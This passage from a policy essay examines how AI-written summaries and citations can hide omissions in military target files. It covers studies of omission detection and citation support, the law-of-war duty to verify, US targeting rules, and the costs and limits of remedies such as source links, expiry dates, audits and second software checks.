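*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by people with those from five early-2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In blind comparisons, human raters preferred the human summary 66% to 90% of the time. The human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but those from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. A reviewer therefore can't treat a summary's coherence as a sign that nothing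 is missing.

Fox and colleagues show how difficult it is for software to check for omissions. They built 500 pairs of medical notes in which one note was sound and the other had a single flaw, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. A model read the transcript of the consultation and scored both notes. Across eight ways of setting up this check, the model gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

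The model had the transcript throughout, so access to the source was not enough. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look at. The check improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones.

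Suppose an army ran that check on 1,000 generated summaries, 100 of which left out a fact that mattered. The check would flag 37 of those 100 and 56 of the other 900. Reviewers would have to open the sources for only 93 files, but 63 incomplete summaries would pass as complete.

People may be better than programs at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite another experiment in which doctors reviewing notes caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors, which is a reason to show the source to a person as well as a program.

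Any automatic check also needs a standard for what matters. OmitEHR learned its standard from summaries that clinicians had written. Software trained the same way on old target files would treat details that earlier analysts habitually left out, such as a playground or a new gate, as unimportant.

### Whether the citation supports the sentence

A link to the source would let the reviewer find the missing "until 2019" in a few seconds, and readers accept fewer wrong answers when they have links. But the link must lead to the right document, and that document must support the sentence.

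*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem and 31% had a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution. A fifth had major accuracy problems, including outdated information.

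Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants each had one in fewer than 25%, according to the EBU and BBC. The share of answers to questions about BBC news that had significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's February 2025 findings to 37% in the later study, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Staff at the consultancy PwC gave 14 models 130 research questions and web access, then checked every link in the resulting reports. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the linked page supported the facts in the citing sentence only 39% to 77% of the time.

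Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% and its successor 54%, while GPT-5.2 scored 59% and GPT-5.4 48%. More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The true rates may be higher, because another model did the grading, it counted uncertain cases as failures, and a link at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. A target file also holds a limited set of documents, which should make accurate citation easier than on the open web.

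Even perfect citations would not solve the informant problem. A summary sentence that reads "building used by fighters", followed by a working link to the informant's report, would probably pass all three of PwC's checks. The link is valuable because a reviewer who follows it sees the rest of the informant's sentence.

### The intelligence agencies' own standards

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine analytic standards for written assessments by American intelligence analysts. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, and separate underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, examined whether AI could comply with the last of these.

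John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded the output of Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the scale that the agencies use for human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe source quality, express uncertainty and distinguish facts from judgments. They did best at analyzing alternatives, staying relevant and arguing clearly and logically. This is a bad combination for a target reviewer, who gets a persuasive argument without the information needed to challenge it. The university's summary gives no scores or model versions, so readers can't tell from it how large the gap was.

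The Multisource AI Scorecard Table applies the same nine standards to AI systems. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) introduced the table with illustrative ratings from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent") on each standard. The table grades a system as a whole, so a program with excellent marks could still omit a qualifier such as "until 2019" when summarizing a particular report.

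Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the scorecard on two tools, one for screening images and one for summarising text. They built one version of each tool meant to score well and another meant to score badly. People trusted the higher-rated systems more, but the researchers warned that higher ratings might not mean better results when people and software worked together. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a method for designing software around the scorecard, gives the same warning. A good rating could therefore make a reviewer less suspicious of a summary that is no more complete.

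There are few direct tests on intelligence reports. In *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question published by Air University, US Air Force intelligence staff ask how to verify that generated summaries are traceable to their sources. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of work on open-source intelligence, found no paper that measured whether AI support led to better decisions. None of the tests described here checked whether a planted dissenting report, like the 2019 remark about Minab, reached the reader.

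### People leave things out too

Human summaries can have the same faults. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, finished intelligence products have always left out the alternative explanations and source biases that analysts weighed while writing them. In Uruzgan, people described reported children first as possible children and then as adolescents, without help from software.

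Notes written by clinicians also leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes from two research collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some notes also made tentative statements definite, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The standard was strict, because a short note can properly leave things out, but these notes were not complete records.

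Human summaries did much better in the other two comparisons, which used summaries that experts wrote for doctors and the reference summaries that Liu's raters preferred. Those writers were writing for publication, while clinicians write notes between patients. A targeting analyst finishing a file before a deadline is probably more like the clinician, so a generated paragraph might not leave out any more detail than the analyst's own.

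Omissions in human-written summaries can be easier to see, however. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), one reviewer pointed out the phrase "inhalation of 100%", from which the writer had dropped the word for oxygen. A reader can tell from the broken phrase that something is missing. Generated text rarely has such visible gaps, and the specialists treated a lack of mistakes as a sign that a summary came from AI.

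An analyst's habits affect only the files that analyst writes, while a model's habits affect every file it summarises. But an army can test a model on thousands of old reports before using it, and correct its instructions if it keeps dropping dates. It can't test and correct a tired analyst this way. Whether an analyst or a model wrote "building used by fighters", the reviewer still needs the informant's report to learn the 2019 date.

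## Rules and software meant to make reviewers check the evidence

The law of war requires armies to verify their targets, but it does not list the documents a reviewer must read, and it leaves armies to decide who reads an informant's report and who reads only a summary. American military and intelligence rules add some detail, and since the Minab strike the Pentagon, Congress and Palantir have each introduced or proposed further checks.

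### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Just Security treats this provision as customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

How much checking is feasible depends on the surroundings and on the time and resources available. An artillery crew under fire can check less than a staff that has weeks to plan an opening attack. Even so, Just Security argues that the information about a target must at least be reasonably current.

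Commanders answer for what they could have known when they made a decision. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it recorded its understanding that commanders must decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The United States applies a similar test, under which a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful is enough, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. Military lawyers have good reason to defend this test, because commanders have to rely on what other people report, and nobody could command if every honest mistake were a violation.

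The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the Geneva Conventions, agreed in its 1987 commentary on Article 57 that planners work from information others give them and cannot know every target personally. It also said that if they have even slight doubt, they must ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. The commentary is not binding, and many armies would find "slight doubt" too strict. But under that standard, a warning that a record is years out of date would require someone to look again.

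It is harder to say whose knowledge counts. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the Belgrade embassy bombing and said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. But it advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. This reasoning is fair to individuals, but it may give everyone in the chain an excuse when the system as a whole has failed.

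If what counts as feasible depends on the resources at hand, an army could also reduce its duty to check by employing fewer reviewers. But Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which, according to Just Security, applies throughout planning and not just when a commander approves the strike. On that reading, cutting reviewers a year before a war arguably matters too.

Lawyers disagree about when a failure to verify becomes a crime. Marta Bo told the Asser Institute that a gross failure can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. Just Security's analysis holds that even gross negligence is unlikely to support a war crime conviction, and points instead to dereliction of duty under American military law. Prosecutors would then have to prove that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform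 it, but not that the officer meant to hit civilians. The wording of internal procedures therefore matters, because it is much easier to prosecute an officer for skipping a required check than an optional one.

### Can a score count as verification?

The argument for letting a machine score count as evidence is serious. Article 57 does not require a particular form of evidence. Commanders already act on radar and other instruments whose workings they cannot inspect, and a well-tested program may be right more often than an informant.

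*The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) examines facial recognition as a related case. The software reports a match or no match, but that answer, as with Lavender, depends on a score and a threshold someone chose. The right threshold depends partly on how controlled the surroundings are and whether a person supervises the system. Andersin concludes that facial recognition can help armies identify people and comply with the law, depending on the conditions, and that commanders need to understand such systems better and take enough time to verify the systems' recommendations.

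The dispute is partly about what "verify" means. If a man is on a list because of his score, rereading the score does not check whether he belongs there. A face match confirms who he is, but not that he is a militant.

The duty in Article 57 also depends on the steps an army could take, not on how sure it is, so no score threshold can satisfy it in every situation. Suppose tests show that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right, and that the recording behind it is three minutes long and one click away. Listening to it is feasible, so the duty covers it however high the score is. If a rocket crew is about to fire, though, a less certain identification may be all that anyone can get in time.

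Software that makes evidence easier to reach makes the duty to check it stricter. An officer who could have opened a satellite image in Maven has a weaker excuse for not looking at it than one who, 20 years ago, would have had to send someone for a printout.

A score must also be enough to overcome the presumption that a person or object is protected from attack. Article 52 of the protocol requires attackers, when in doubt, to treat a school or another normally civilian place as civilian. Under a 2023 revision to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, commanders must likewise presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual sets no percentage for how strong that information must be.

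The ICRC has argued since 2019 that AI should support human judgment in war, not replace it. Just Security concludes that responsibility for verification cannot pass to an algorithm and that a person must remain accountable when a strike is approved. Neither specifies how much that person has to read.

### What American rules require

The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike but leaves vetting optional. Under a section that the Joint Staff called a "key update", commands should set guidance for reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for identifying targets, according to the Los Angeles Times. Each command can decide its criteria and how much evidence to require.

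Just Security reads the doctrine as already requiring staff to use current data and review intelligence of all kinds, and as barring them from simply accepting a classification inherited from a database. If so, copying an old entry into a target file departs from doctrine, though commanders may depart from it when they judge that circumstances require it. The doctrine's weakness is that it requires accurate intelligence but not the procedure that would test it.

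The intelligence agencies have more detailed rules about sources. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, which may mean mentioning the age of the information and the source's access and possible bias. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires them to cite the reports they used and describe those sources. An analyst who followed both directives would have told the reader that a single untested informant had last placed fighters in the building in 2019.

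These directives cover the analytic reports that intelligence agencies distribute, so they may not apply to a yellow box in Maven or a paragraph that a commander's staff generate for their own use. They also require analysts to supply citations but don't require anyone to open them.

A framework that accompanied President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise. That rule may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex. He also kept commanders responsible for lawful use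 and called for rigorous testing.

### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023. The 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists. A 2026 Senate bill defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that a human operator has already selected.

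A Tomahawk fired at coordinates a commander has approved therefore counts as hitting a target a person selected, even if software suggested the target and wrote the summary that persuaded the commander. The definition sets no minimum for what selecting involves, so an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still selected it. The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

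The directive does not yet seem to cover software like Maven, since the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend it to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including systems for developing targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He argued that in ordinary planning, many people with different expertise check one another, while nobody can easily see how AI reached its answer. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, also wanted oversight, but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved.

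Clark is probably too generous to ordinary planning, since many people checked the Belgrade file and missed the same mistake.

The Pentagon may already have replaced the 2023 directive. Trump's June memorandum gave it 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an update and required yearly reviews after that. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to use their own judgment. People still disagree about the directive's definitions, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them over starting again.

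The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill has firmer requirements. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. If these rules covered software that only recommends targets, investigators could see what a program had relied on. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

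The Senate bill assigns much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in mid-October, according to The Straits Times, so none of these provisions was law yet.

### What each remedy would catch

The table compares the main remedies by the mistakes they could expose and the time they would take from reviewers.

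| Remedy | What it can catch | Reviewer's time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Missing dates, doubts and weak sources | Minutes, if the reviewer opens them | Intelligence agencies must cite sources in their reports; target files vary |
| Expiry dates | Outdated information | A new look at each expired entry | In doctrine, but commanders can bypass them |
| Links between databases | Errors that someone has already noticed | Little | Unfinished |
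| Comparison with public maps | Civilian use, wrong function | Only for flagged sites | The Pentagon began a related effort in June 2026 |
| Palantir's re-check | Conflicts in the intelligence | Only for flagged targets | In use, according to one unnamed source |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Civilians and protected buildings nearby | Mostly the specialists' own | Never mandatory |
| Minimum review time | Nothing by itself | The whole minimum, every time | A proposal |
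| Sample audits | Repeated mistakes by software or staff | Hours for each audit | Israel reportedly held one for Lavender |

A link to each source adds little work because the reviewer does not have to open every one. If a summary condenses 40 reports that each take two minutes to read, reading them all takes 80 minutes. But the case for a strike usually depends on a few statements, such as what the building is, who uses it and when someone last checked. If four of the reports support those statements, reading them takes eight minutes. A reviewer without clearance for a report could instead see its date, the number of sources and how each source got its information.

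An expiry date works only if it is counted from the date of the newest photograph or report supporting the entry. In the main American database, it is counted from the last edit.

Keeping database entries current can take little staff time if the work happens before a war. Suppose a database holds 10,000 fixed sites and one in 1,000 changes use each year. Checking each site for 20 minutes every two years would take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one full-time analyst's work. Around ten entries would be out of date at any time, compared with about 100 if nobody had checked for ten years. Real reviews may take much longer, but the calculation shows why it's a mistake to leave the work until the last weeks before an attack.

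Commanders can still override an expiry date, as they reportedly did before Minab. Each override should cover one site and include a reason, because a commander who signs for 1,000 expired entries at once has not considered them individually.

Linking databases would pass on doubts that someone has already recorded, such as the 2019 remark about Minab. The April 2026 doctrine calls for everyone involved in targeting to share standardised data and "not rely on local databases". But linking also copies errors, as in Belgrade, so each entry needs to show where it came from. Reviewers may also receive more remarks than they can read. One solution would be to suspend a target automatically when a remark questions its function, until someone answers the remark.

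Public maps provide a source outside the military's records, which the other software checks may not. Software could compare proposed targets with a site such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for a person to examine. The Pentagon introduced a similar project in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets are now civilian buildings, and the software flags eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 50. Reviewers would examine the 58 flagged files in 19 hours, or 2.4 hours for each civilian building found. If they examined all 1,000 files and found all ten, they would spend 33 hours for each building found.

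The comparison would miss an unmarked clinic or a warehouse full of displaced families. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school, so a flagged target should be checked by a person, not removed automatically.

After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it caught or missed, or how often it was wrong. If the function reads only what is already in Maven, it could find a photograph that contradicts a label but not a remark in a database Maven cannot reach.

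If users must switch a safeguard on, someone has to know that it is off. Bo argues that failing to set up a system's warnings about old data properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

Civilian-harm specialists map a target's surroundings, estimate how many civilians are present and develop less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. Making their review mandatory for planned attacks would give someone other than the person who nominated the target a reason to look for civilians. But Centcom would need to hire more of these specialists, or their review would soon become another quickly signed approval. In October the command met with technical experts and some foreign allies for a symposium on reducing civilian harm, according to The Straits Times.

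A minimum review time is the easiest rule to write and to evade. A reviewer can open a file, wait 20 minutes and approve it. American vetting rules set deadlines, which are maximum times for a check rather than minimums. At 20 minutes each, a reviewer could handle 24 files in eight hours. The main benefit of a minimum would be to limit how many targets an army can approve with its present staff, since officers who want more targets would have to find more reviewers. The files would still need to contain enough useful material to occupy a reviewer for 20 minutes.

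An audit cannot protect people whose files it does not sample, but it can show which kinds of mistakes recur. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At 20 minutes a file, the check takes 100 hours. The result is reliable only if the auditors use evidence that the original reviewers did not, and it no longer applies once someone changes the software or the threshold.

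The near-miss reports in the Senate bill would add cases that an audit could not find. The Israeli officer who noticed that a call was about payments, not grenade launchers, caught the mistake before anyone acted on it. If nobody records such cases, an army learns about a recurring fault only after it has led to a death.

Better logs would take up none of reviewers' time. The log in Palantir's brochure, which records a target's moves between stages, could also record which sources each reviewer opened and for how long. Bo suggests audit trails built on blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter secretly, though an ordinary log that the reviewing unit cannot edit may be enough. The log would not prove that a reviewer understood a document, but it would settle many arguments by showing when nobody had opened it.

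### When a second machine check makes things worse

Several of these remedies add a second program to check the first. Reviewers may trust the second program too, much as some Centcom staff relied on Maven for a check that may not have existed.

Whether the check helps depends on how much less carefully people read afterwards. Let *c* be the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch without it, *m* the share that the software flags, and *d* the share that reviewers catch among the wrong targets the software has passed. If reviewers reject every wrong target that the software flags, the check reduces mistakes only when

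(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*) < 1 − *c*.

Suppose reviewers alone catch 60 of 100 wrong targets, and the software catches 37%, the rate Fox and colleagues measured for a program that looked for missing facts in medical notes.

| Share reviewers catch after the software passes a file | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| No software check | 40 |
| 60%, as careful as before | 25 |
| 37% | 40 |
| 10% | 57 |

Below about 37%, the new safeguard does harm. If the software caught more than 60% of wrong targets by itself, it would help even if reviewers stopped reading, though the army would miss any further mistakes they might have caught. These figures assume that people and software miss different things. If the software catches mainly the obvious mistakes that reviewers would have noticed anyway, the gain is smaller, and a smaller drop in reviewers' care is enough to cancel it.

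The objection is therefore a good reason to measure the effect, but not to reject every second check. An army could find *d* by planting files with known mistakes that the software passes and counting how many its reviewers reject. It would have to remove the planted files before anyone could order a strike.

Reviewers can check both facts in a message such as "public map shows a school here; newest image in file is from 2019", but a green tick or a second score gives them nothing to examine. When the software finds no problem, it should list the sources it compared, with their dates, and the ones it could not reach. Such a list would have shown the Centcom staff whether anything had checked the age of the data.

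An army could also run the second check after reviewers record their decisions, so that nobody reads a file knowing that the software has passed it. But reviewers would still know that another check follows theirs. Before the Belgrade bombing, everyone assumed that somebody else would catch a mistake, and reviewers could assume the same unless the army also counts the mistakes that each of them lets through.
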